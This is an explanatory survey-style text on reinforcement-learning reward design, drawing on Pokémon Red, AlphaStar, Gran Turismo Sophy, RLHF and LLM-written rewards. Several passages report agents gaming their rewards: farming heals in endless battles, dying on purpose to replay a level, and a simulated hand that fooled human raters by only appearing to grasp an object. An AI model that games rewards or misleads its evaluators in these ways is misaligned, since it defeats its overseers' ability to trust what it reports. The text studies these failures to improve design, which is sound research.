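The first three terms reward an agent for gaining an advantage in health, for inflicting conditions such as poison, and for knocking out the opponent's Pokémon. Although winning has a weight of 100, the agents tended to use healing moves to stay alive in clearly lost positions. Once an agent can no longer win, its moves may differ only in the smaller rewards they earn. The paper calls this evidence qualitative and does not report how often the agents behaved this way.

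### Four rewards in Pokémon Red

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) removed or changed individual rewards and retrained their agent each time to see what each reward contributed. Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large world, catches and trains Pokémon, and fights other trainers, including eight gym leaders. The project grew out of an agent that Peter Whidden, one of the researchers, presented in a 2023 video with more than 7.5 million views.

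The researchers aimed for roughly the first fifth of the game. On the way, the agent has to defeat Brock, the first gym leader, cross a cave to Cerulean City, and complete a short quest for a character called Bill. They gave it four rewards:

| Reward | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each important battle or step in a quest | Progress through the story |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each location not yet visited in that game | Exploring beyond the first town |
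| Healing | 2.5 times the share of its health that each Pokémon regains | Using healing items and Pokémon Centers, which restore health |
| Levels | 0.5 for each of the team's first 22 levels, then 0.125 | Training and catching Pokémon without endless fights against weak ones |

They trained each version five times. These are the averages, with Squirtle as the agent's first Pokémon unless the table names another:

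| Version | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Completed Bill's quest | Heals per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 99% | 85% | 11% | 12.8 |
| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Navigation reward ten times as large | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 0% | 1.5 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 32% | 11.7 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399.3 |
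| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 8.7 |

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited only 35 locations on average and achieved nothing the researchers tracked. With ten times the reward, it visited 3,284, fewer than the 4,275 with the normal reward, and it avoided battles and menus because they used up steps it could have spent exploring. A developer who saw this agent leave the first town might have thought the larger reward had worked.

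The healing reward had the same flaw as the bicycle reward, since it rewarded regained health without penalizing lost health. The agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in the cave. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed drained health from the Zubat, the Zubat's Leech Life drained it back, and the battle continued almost indefinitely. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center to collect the reward again. In three other versions of the experiment, at least one of the five runs produced an agent that fought near the first town and returned to the player's mother to heal.

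Removing the reward stopped this, but visits to Pokémon Centers fell from about 19 per game to almost none. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player returns to the last Center visited, or home if there has been none. The agent lost its whole team between nine and ten times a game and had to walk back from the first town each time. The healing reward had therefore also been teaching it to set up a nearby place to restart. A potential that rose and fell with the team's health might have removed the incentive for endless battles, but Pleines and colleagues did not test one.

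Agents trained without the level reward completed an average of 4.60 of the seven milestones, compared with 4.19 for agents trained with all four rewards. The strongest Pokémon reached about the same level in both groups, probably because the battles that counted as events also gave plenty of experience. The small improvement may be due to chance because results varied widely between runs, but there is little sign that the level reward was needed.

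Discounting future rewards also affected how the agent played. When one version of the agent chose its own first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. It did so because Squirtle was one step further away, though an observer might conclude that it preferred Charmander's way of fighting. With a discount factor of 0.997, receiving an event reward of 2 one step later reduces its value by 0.006. Defeating Brock took over 3,000 steps, and at that distance a reward of 2 is worth only about 0.0002. The extra step therefore mattered about 25 times as much as the reward for beating Brock.

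No version reached the third gym, where a tree blocks the way. To remove it, the agent has to find an item that teaches the move Cut, teach the move to a suitable Pokémon, and use Cut in front of the tree. The researchers think this would require yet another reward, which might create new loopholes. More recent work has not made training much less fragile. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents often get stuck repeating actions, opening menus or wandering about. It adds explicit measures against loops and concentrates on the first few tasks, up to the first battle with the player's rival.

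### How experts choose rewards

Most designers find their rewards by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues also studied ten papers closely, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of a time step. Readers of the other nine could not have checked the reward from the paper alone.

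*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of designing rewards by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used this method for their latest reward. The paper also reports experiments with a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

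The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one function, agents stayed fed for about 12,600 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8. When the researchers compared four algorithms using 107 functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that works well may therefore suit only the algorithm and settings its designer used.

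Next, the researchers gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. They counted the reward as valid if that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had specified the wrong task, even though the grid had at most 36 squares.

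The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation is without considering how rewards add up. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the values seem sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent might earn 9 × 0.3 on the way, eat for ten steps at 1 each, and then walk back thirsty for nine steps at −1. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

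The researchers heard 83% of participants reason this way, and only 30% mention that rewards accumulate. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that situation. That reward failed when the food was far away.

All but one of the participants added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the real task's reward alone. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues count a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had tried earlier did clearly better than the one they submitted. This is weaker evidence than the 53%, because comparing several earlier rewards under three algorithms makes it more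 likely that one of them does better by chance. The study also covers only one small game, which had an exact measure of success. Designers of larger tasks often lack such a measure, so they may find it even harder to notice a mistake.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that agents should allow for such mistakes. The agent treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, it considers which other goals would fit that evidence and avoids actions that could be bad under some of them. Booth and colleagues' results support this view, since many of their participants' rewards were right for neighbouring corners but wrong for opposite ones.

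### What to check after each change

A designer can find many faults before training. One way is to write down a few possible games, including an endless loop and one in which the agent does nothing, rank them by preference, and calculate their returns with the agent's discount factor. In the corridor, this shows that pacing earns a higher return than finishing. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences about behaviour, but warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The designer should also look for any reward the agent can collect repeatedly without an offsetting penalty, and make sure that every potential is zero wherever a game can stop.

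After training, the designer needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward, such as races finished or gym leaders defeated. Totals for each reward term, and counts of the behaviour that triggers it, show where the agent's reward comes from. An average of 399 heals per game, compared with 23 for human players, is a clear sign of a problem even without watching a replay. The games with the highest reward are good ones to watch first, because an agent that has found a loophole will probably be exploiting it there.

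Designers should also repeat tests the agent passed before the change, since the larger navigation reward nearly eliminated wins against Brock. They should train the agent more than once, because a single run has an 80% chance of missing a loophole that appears in one run out of five. The tests should use varied layouts, and difficult ones may not be the most revealing. In simulations for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed a reward that made a self-driving car crash.

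A designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor has to test the reward again, even if the reward is the same. Training once without the new term is also worthwhile, because the agent may learn the skill anyway, as OpenAI's agent did with creep blocking, and a later version of the agent could exploit any term that stays in the reward.

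## Changing the training environment

A new reward term can teach an agent only about things that happen in its games. If an agent never reaches the exit, raising the reward for reaching it from 1 to 100 changes nothing. Rewards for intermediate steps can lead it there, but they may also create loopholes. A designer can instead leave the reward alone and change the environment so that the agent reaches the exit more often. The designer might start the agent closer to the exit, give it different levels, or choose its opponents.

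### Starting near the end

In the key-and-door game, an agent that acts randomly follows a particular ten-action route about once in a million attempts. If it starts three steps from the exit, its chance of choosing the right three actions is one in 4³, or one in 64.

The designer can then move the start back one step at a time. An agent that starts four steps away and already knows the last three moves has only one new move to learn, and a random choice is right one time in four. If the agent starts one step from the exit and always repeats what it has learned, it needs about 4 attempts for each of the ten moves, or 40 in all. Real agents have to succeed many times before they learn a move, so they need more attempts than this, but still far fewer than a million.

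*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) applied this method to an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure from rooms full of traps. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. An agent that acts at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

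The researchers recorded one demonstration that lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. At first, the agent started every game near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts scored as many points as the demonstrator had from there on, the software moved the starting point slightly earlier. In the first room, for example, the agent would start in front of the key, then halfway up the ladder, then just before the skull.

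The agent earned reward only for the game's points, not for copying the demonstrator, so it was free to play differently. It eventually scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game, compared with 41,098 for the best earlier method. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about.

Other researchers had already started games from points in a demonstration, but without working backwards from the end. Salimans and Chen found this gradual backward order "vitally important" for benefiting at all from the demonstration. They also found that the starting point had to move according to the agent's success, not on a fixed schedule. They give no figures for either comparison.

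The agent's skill depended heavily on the conditions it had trained in. The game has no randomness, so the researchers added some. When the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame, the average score fell to about 10,000. When the agent took a random action 1% of the time, the average fell to 8,400. A random delay of up to 30 steps at the start did little harm, so the agent had probably learned more than a fixed sequence of button presses. But it often could not recover from disturbances during play. Salimans and Chen say such disturbances also lower people's scores, though by less.

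The method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. One difficulty is that an agent has to keep trying new actions to learn, and these can ruin a long game. If an agent made a random choice 1% of the time and every such choice were fatal, it would complete a route of 100 choices 37% of the time, but a route of 500 choices less than 1% of the time. Salimans and Chen had to tune the amount of randomness carefully for Montezuma's Revenge and found no settings that worked for the other two games. They trained the full agent only once, because training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so nobody knows how reliably the method would produce the same result.

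### How many levels an agent needs

An agent that always plays the same level can do well by memorising it. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. They trained eight agents, each on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every game, about two million in total. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times, with different training levels each time.

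Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The difference was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent trained on unlimited levels did best on new ones. A developer who sees an agent master a few hundred hand-built levels has therefore learned little about how it will play a new one. The number of levels required also depends on the network design, since a different design did better on new levels whatever the size of the training set.

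In a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered across platforms, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on those training levels. This is surprising because a larger set should be harder to master. Cobbe and colleagues think the mixture of easy and hard levels works as an unplanned curriculum. With enough levels, memorising each one is no longer practical, and what an agent learns on the easy levels helps it with the harder ones.

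Random disturbances in training can also help. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on only 500 levels, sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one improved its play on new levels more than any of four standard methods of preventing memorisation did. Similar disturbances might have made the Montezuma's Revenge agent less fragile, though they would also have made its long route harder to complete. But Cobbe and colleagues also cite experiments in which maze-playing agents memorised their levels despite randomly repeated actions and random starting positions.

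Adding training levels helps only if the levels vary in the relevant feature. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, but it still ran past coins that had been moved, because the coin had been in the same place in every training level.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

In a competitive game, the opponents determine much of what an agent experiences. Self-play supplies opponents of the right strength, but the agent can cycle through the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent that plays only against its latest version may switch from one to the next indefinitely, each time forgetting how to beat a strategy it will soon face again.

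DeepMind tried to prevent this in its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, by training a league of agents together. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the three roles in the league:

| Role | Whom it plays in training | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Main agents and all past players, especially those that beat it | 3, one for each race |
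| Main exploiter | Only the current main agents | 3 |
| League exploiter | All past players | 6 |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. An exploiter only has to find a strategy that defeats its targets, even if it plays badly in general. The targets then have to learn a defence. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier state so that they would look for new weaknesses. It also added frozen copies of all the agents to the league, which contained almost 900 players after 44 days.

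The main agents played past opponents in proportion to how often those opponents beat them. If three past opponents win 60%, 30% and 10% of their games against a main agent, the agent plays the one that wins 60% six times as often as the one that wins 10%. It therefore rarely plays opponents it can already beat.

To test whether the exploiters helped, the researchers trained smaller leagues and compared the main agents by Elo rating. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained without exploiters.

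A rating can also hide forgetting. Agents trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for agents that also played past versions. But the self-play agents won only 46% of games on average against the past version that was hardest for them to beat, compared with 71% for the others. A developer who tracked only the ratings would have seen little reason to keep past versions as opponents.

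The league could not discover everything by itself. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. It is very unlikely to carry out the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well by chance. DeepMind therefore used replays of human games in several ways, and measured what each one added:

| Use of human replays | Elo rating |
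|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation of human play, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitating agent's play | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without replays was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418. When training started from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. The larger gains came from keeping the agent close to human strategies throughout training, so in this case people's knowledge of the game did more than save time at the beginning.

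These experiments used one map, one pairing of races and a limited amount of training. An agent without replays might have improved with more training, and the exploiters might have mattered more or less in the full league.

Vinyals and colleagues also report win rates by race, which the critical essay about AlphaStar lacked. In the final tests, the Protoss and Terran agents won 20 of 27 games against human Zerg players and 23 of 33 against everyone else, so they did not show the weakness against Zerg described in the essay. The Zerg agent had the lowest rating of the three, which fits the essay's lower assessment of it. However, the samples are small, and the online system matched AlphaStar with opponents of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues also note that the tests do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

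### How Gran Turismo Sophy lost and then won

Sony AI's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, lost to a team of champion drivers in July 2021 and beat the same team in October. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it to play Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game.

The agent soon learned to drive fast when it was alone on the track. It earned reward for progress along the track and lost reward for leaving the track or hitting a wall. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the researchers' data, and after at least nine more days its lap times were better than any human's.

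Racing against others was harder, partly because some skills require an opponent to be in the right place. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind another car on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance may come a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on that side. The researchers asked a retired competitive driver which situations were likely to decide a race on each track. They then started many training runs in varied versions of those situations, with simple programs steering some opponents along chosen lines.

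Copies of the agent were not sufficient opponents. A person may brake slightly earlier for a corner than a copy would, and an agent that has never experienced this will run into the back of the person's car. The researchers therefore added selected agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. The mixture mattered because agents that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while agents that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

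Collisions were also hard to penalize in the reward, because human stewards decide from context who deserves a penalty, but the agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. When the researchers tried to base the penalties on blame, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), testers warned a week before the July event that the agent would be disqualified for its conduct. The company says the agent was crashing into opponents "on purpose". The team adjusted the rewards and trained new agents within the week.

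For the final races, the team penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. On the fastest track, Circuit de la Sarthe, increasing this penalty made the agent drive timidly. The team instead added a narrower penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as hitting another car from behind on a straight.

On 2 July, four copies of the agent raced against four of the world's best players on three tracks. Each driver scored between 1 and 10 points per race, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The agents led 40 to 38 after two races but lost the event 86 to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) explains how the developers investigated three faults.

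One agent spun off the track. The logs showed that it used one policy for driving alone and another for driving in traffic, and that it had switched to the traffic policy in the middle of a turn. That policy normally took this section of the track more cautiously and could not control the car at the speed and position it had at the switch. The developers replaced the two policies with a single, deeper network and trained it in both situations.

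The agents had also failed to catch the leaders, although they had been nearly 1.5 seconds a lap faster in qualifying. The agent that spun off drove the fastest lap of the night once it was alone, so the developers suspected that the agents slowed down whenever another car was ahead, even a distant one. They tested this by placing an opponent about 60 metres in front, and the agent again drove more slowly than it should have.

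The developers then examined the agent's stored training experience and found few situations in which an opponent was 30 to 75 metres ahead. The agent had come to rely on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres, although other inputs gave the car's exact distance and speed. The developers removed the misleading input and added training scenarios in which the agent had to catch a car that far ahead. They also added a test for unnecessary slowing on every track.

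The third fault appeared on the last lap. An agent overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka with a slingshot pass, but when he tried to pass it back, it braked and let him through. Its training opponents had been too weak to catch up once they fell behind, so it had rarely needed to defend its position. The developers trained better opponents and built a test that recreated Yamanaka's pass.

On 21 October, the agents won the return match by 104 points to 52, taking the first two places in every race. At Sarthe, one agent fell to last place after an early collision but still won. It took the lead by passing Yamanaka at almost the same spot where he had overtaken an agent in July.

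The faults did not recur, which supports the developers' diagnoses. The score cannot show how much each change contributed, because they also changed the size of the network, some of the rewards and other settings. In separate experiments, Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the October training and raced the resulting agents, four against four, against a slightly weaker version. The two teams shared 39 points per race:

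| Training | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19.73 |
| Without the slingshot-pass scenarios | 18.57 |
| Without the reward for gaining ground on opponents | 14.88 |

The scenarios gave the agent chances to practise overtaking. They made it more reliable in a specific test of the slingshot pass but had a modest effect on the overall score. The passing reward mattered more, because without it an agent could earn plenty of reward for progress by following a fast opponent rather than risking a collision to overtake it.

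The October agent still had weaknesses. It usually passed at the first opportunity, even if that left its opponent enough of the straight to pass it back. It would also take risks to overtake a driver who would soon have to slow down to serve a penalty. Its observations also limited it because they represented other cars as single points. Sony AI reports that a newer agent, which drives from camera images, did better than the original on one track because it could see which way its opponents were facing.

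### Forgetting old skills and choosing an order

As an agent practises one skill, it can lose another. Wurman and colleagues chose how often each scenario should appear in training, but the agent learned from random samples of its stored experience. By chance, some samples contained too little of one scenario, and the agent often lost the skill it taught from one round of training to the next. The researchers then stored each type of scenario separately and fixed its share of every sample, which made the skills more stable. When they removed both the separate stores and the slingshot-pass scenarios, the average team score fell from 18.57 to 16.73.

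Even so, one version might be slightly better at the slingshot pass and slightly worse in a tight series of corners, so the latest version was not necessarily the best one to race. The developers ran saved versions through tests and tournaments, and a committee chose among the best with the help of test drivers. At Sarthe in October, they used one version for the chaotic first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race.

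Wurman and colleagues made every scenario available throughout training and report that they needed no curriculum from easy scenarios to hard ones. An earlier overtaking agent for the same game, listed in a timeline by Gran Turismo, had used one. The result also seems to conflict with what Salimans and Chen found, which was that a gradual order was essential.

The difference may be due to how often the agents earned reward. The racing agent earned reward for every metre of progress, so it could learn something from a difficult scenario on the first day. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that starts too far from the next key gets no reward and learns nothing. If rewards are frequent and the tasks vary in difficulty, a designer can reasonably try a random mixture first, and order the tasks by difficulty only if the agent never succeeds at the hard ones.

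To find out whether a curriculum was necessary, the designer has to train another agent without it for just as long and test both in the original game. OpenAI made this comparison for the lane assignments in Dota 2 and found little difference. Wurman and colleagues' agent became a champion without an ordered curriculum. They do not report training a version with one, which might have learned faster.

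## How much human input training needs

Gran Turismo Sophy became a champion without an ordered curriculum, but it had a lot of human help. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that all reinforcement learning depends on people, because somebody has to define the problem, observations, actions and reward, and decide whether the agent is ready to use. They are right, but their argument doesn't establish how much human work an agent needs, since it applies whether that work took an afternoon or years.

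Before training, people write the rules and the reward and choose what the agent observes, so an agent that uses no human data may still depend heavily on human design. During training, people can rate the agent's behaviour, block harmful actions, or redesign the task when the agent gets stuck. They can also supply data, such as recorded games for the agent to imitate.

### Agents that learn without human games

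DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

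The researchers who built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. The imitating network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Human games mattered much more to AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. This is probably because AlphaGo Zero could use the exact rules of Go to look ahead, and each game ended after a few hundred moves, while AlphaStar's games took thousands of steps and it could see only part of the map.

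AlphaGo Zero lacked human knowledge of strategy, but people gave it the rules and the scoring system. They also designed its search, gave it a network suited to a grid, and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. The rules of Go determine the winner, so nobody had to devise a measure of success.

Minecraft has no such built-in result, and the designers' choices are easier to see. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its environment will respond and practises on those predictions. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a curriculum. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, and dig deep underground.

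In each episode, DreamerV3 earned 1 point the first time it reached each of twelve milestones, which included a log, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond. People chose these milestones using their knowledge of the steps that lead to a diamond, but the agent still had to discover how to reach each one. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that chooses actions partly at random seldom holds a button down for long enough to break one.

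Looking only at the final training run can also hide human work, such as the ten months of changes that came before OpenAI's Rerun.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents that never received the task's own reward. Instead, people watched pairs of short clips of the agent and chose the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict a reward for each step that would explain those choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model gives this probability that a person will prefer the first:

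P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two clips' total rewards, R₁ and R₂, are 3 and 2, the probability that a person chooses the first clip is about 0.73. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the model to raise R₂ relative to R₁. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. This keeps a few careless answers from distorting the rewards too much.

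Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays and learns from the predicted rewards. Software selects pairs of clips of its play, each one or two seconds long, and favours pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree. People compare the clips, and the reward model trains on their choices. As the agent improves, people compare clips of behaviour it did not show when training began.

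Human judgements collected later in training matter because a reward model trained only on clips of early, weak play could not reliably evaluate what the agent did later. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents that controlled simulated robots did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. In Atari games, training with 5,500 comparisons per game gave more mixed results. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which had no existing reward, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

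The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each, and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The estimate excludes the researchers' own work, including their instructions to the judges. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot learned better from human choices than from choices that software made using the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot was upright, effectively a form of reward shaping.

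Human comparisons can also reward an agent for only appearing to succeed. In *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The reward model learned from people's mistaken judgments. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have reinforced the trick, whereas a second camera or a sensor on the object could have exposed it.

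### Blocking catastrophic actions

When a single action can cause serious harm, comparing clips afterward is too late. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked actions that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about four hours, a program trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

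The method prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous actions were easy to recognise, and the agent learned the game just as well. Agents that were only penalised, not blocked, continued to cause catastrophes. As they learned to avoid the danger, they encountered it less often and eventually forgot what they had learned.

The researchers had less success with Road Runner, in which a bird runs from a coyote. Agents had learned to score more by getting killed late in the first level and replaying it. The blocking program reduced these deaths but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the program failed to recognise as dangerous. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) says that this approach could train agents "without a single catastrophe", but that is true only of the simpler cases.

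The labour grows quickly when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a person needs t seconds to check each action, the blocking program needs N examples of catastrophic actions, and a share ρ of all actions is catastrophic. The total time is then

C = tN/ρ

If a person takes one second to check each action, training needs 100 catastrophic examples, and one action in 100 is catastrophic, the person has to watch for just under three hours. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, collecting the same 100 examples takes about 2,800 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would require an infeasible amount of labour in more challenging environments. Creating dangerous situations in a simulator would provide examples sooner, but somebody would have to know which situations to create.

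### Feedback that people mean as a message

People can also reward or punish an agent directly as they watch it. Most learning algorithms treat these responses as quantities to add up, but people may mean something else by them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two explanations of how people teach. The first is that they give rewards so that the desired behaviour earns the most reward in the long run. The second is that they use each reward to tell the learner that it has just done the right thing. The experiments strongly favoured the second explanation.

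*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier paper from the same research, reached a similar conclusion using a virtual animal-training task. In one experiment, people responded to isolated actions. In another, they taught a learner whose behaviour changed over time, so they could see some of the effects of their feedback. Both results were consistent with people commenting on individual actions.

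This way of teaching can train an agent to repeat the same moves instead of reaching its goal. Suppose a teacher wants a virtual dog to follow a path to a door, and gives 1 point for each correct step and takes away 0.5 for each step back. Both responses make sense as comments, but the dog gains 0.5 points each time it steps forward and back, so it can learn to pace like the agent in the four-cell corridor. The practitioners who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty made a similar mistake.

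One remedy is to change the algorithm so that it treats praise as evidence that an action was right. Christiano and colleagues' reward model similarly uses people's comparisons as evidence about the reward instead of adding them up directly.

### A few human games among thousands

People can also teach an agent by playing against it. Kalles tested this in *On Measuring the Impact of Human Actions in the Machine Learning*, using a board game whose aim is to move a pawn into the opponent's base. Two computer players trained against each other in five stages of 10,000 games. Each stage also included ten games in which a person played white, so only one game in a thousand involved a person.

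Kalles compared players that had human games from the start with players that had first completed another 50,000 games without people. Each pair's white player then played 1,000 games against the other pair's black player. The pair with early human games won 1,185 of the 2,000 games, or 59%. When he repeated the experiment with stages of 1,000 automatic games, it won 66%. He suggests that the other pair had learned poor habits that were hard to replace.

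These results support involving people early, but they do not show how much people helped, because both pairs included human games in their training. Measuring that would have required a third pair trained without human games. Kalles also seems to have trained each pair only once per experiment, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

In a follow-up, *Player co-modelling in a strategy board game*, Kalles reduced the number of human games per thousand automatic games from ten to one. Among players that had human games from the start, those with ten per thousand won about 58% of their tournament games, compared with about 40% for those with one. Kalles infers that there may be a minimum useful rate of human involvement. But the second group had only five human games in total, compared with 50 for the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rate or the total made the difference.

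Analysing the results took more time than playing the human games. Kalles estimates that the first set of experiments used about a month of computing, and that people spent about twice as long processing the data, plotting the results and deciding which to use. Replacing the human opponent with a program would have saved little of that work.

### Rewards written by language models

Software can now do some of the design work too. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and the environment's source code, and had it write several candidate reward functions for simulated robots. The system trained an agent with each one, sent the results back to GPT-4, and prompted it to improve them. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. People still supplied the simulator, the task descriptions and the measure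 of success used to choose which rewards to keep.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward function. Several of its tasks closely resemble the key-and-door game. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first writes a reward function, and an agent trains with it for 500 games. Software then warns that the agent may be collecting reward without completing the task if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in less than 20% of games. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the agent succeeds in less than 10% of games, the software warns that the added reward may be too weak. The model can revise the reward function up to three times before the final training.

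These are the average success rates over ten training runs:

| Game | No added reward | Model's first attempt | Model's revised reward | Human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: search a corridor and rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap: cross without touching lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
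| FourRooms: find the goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

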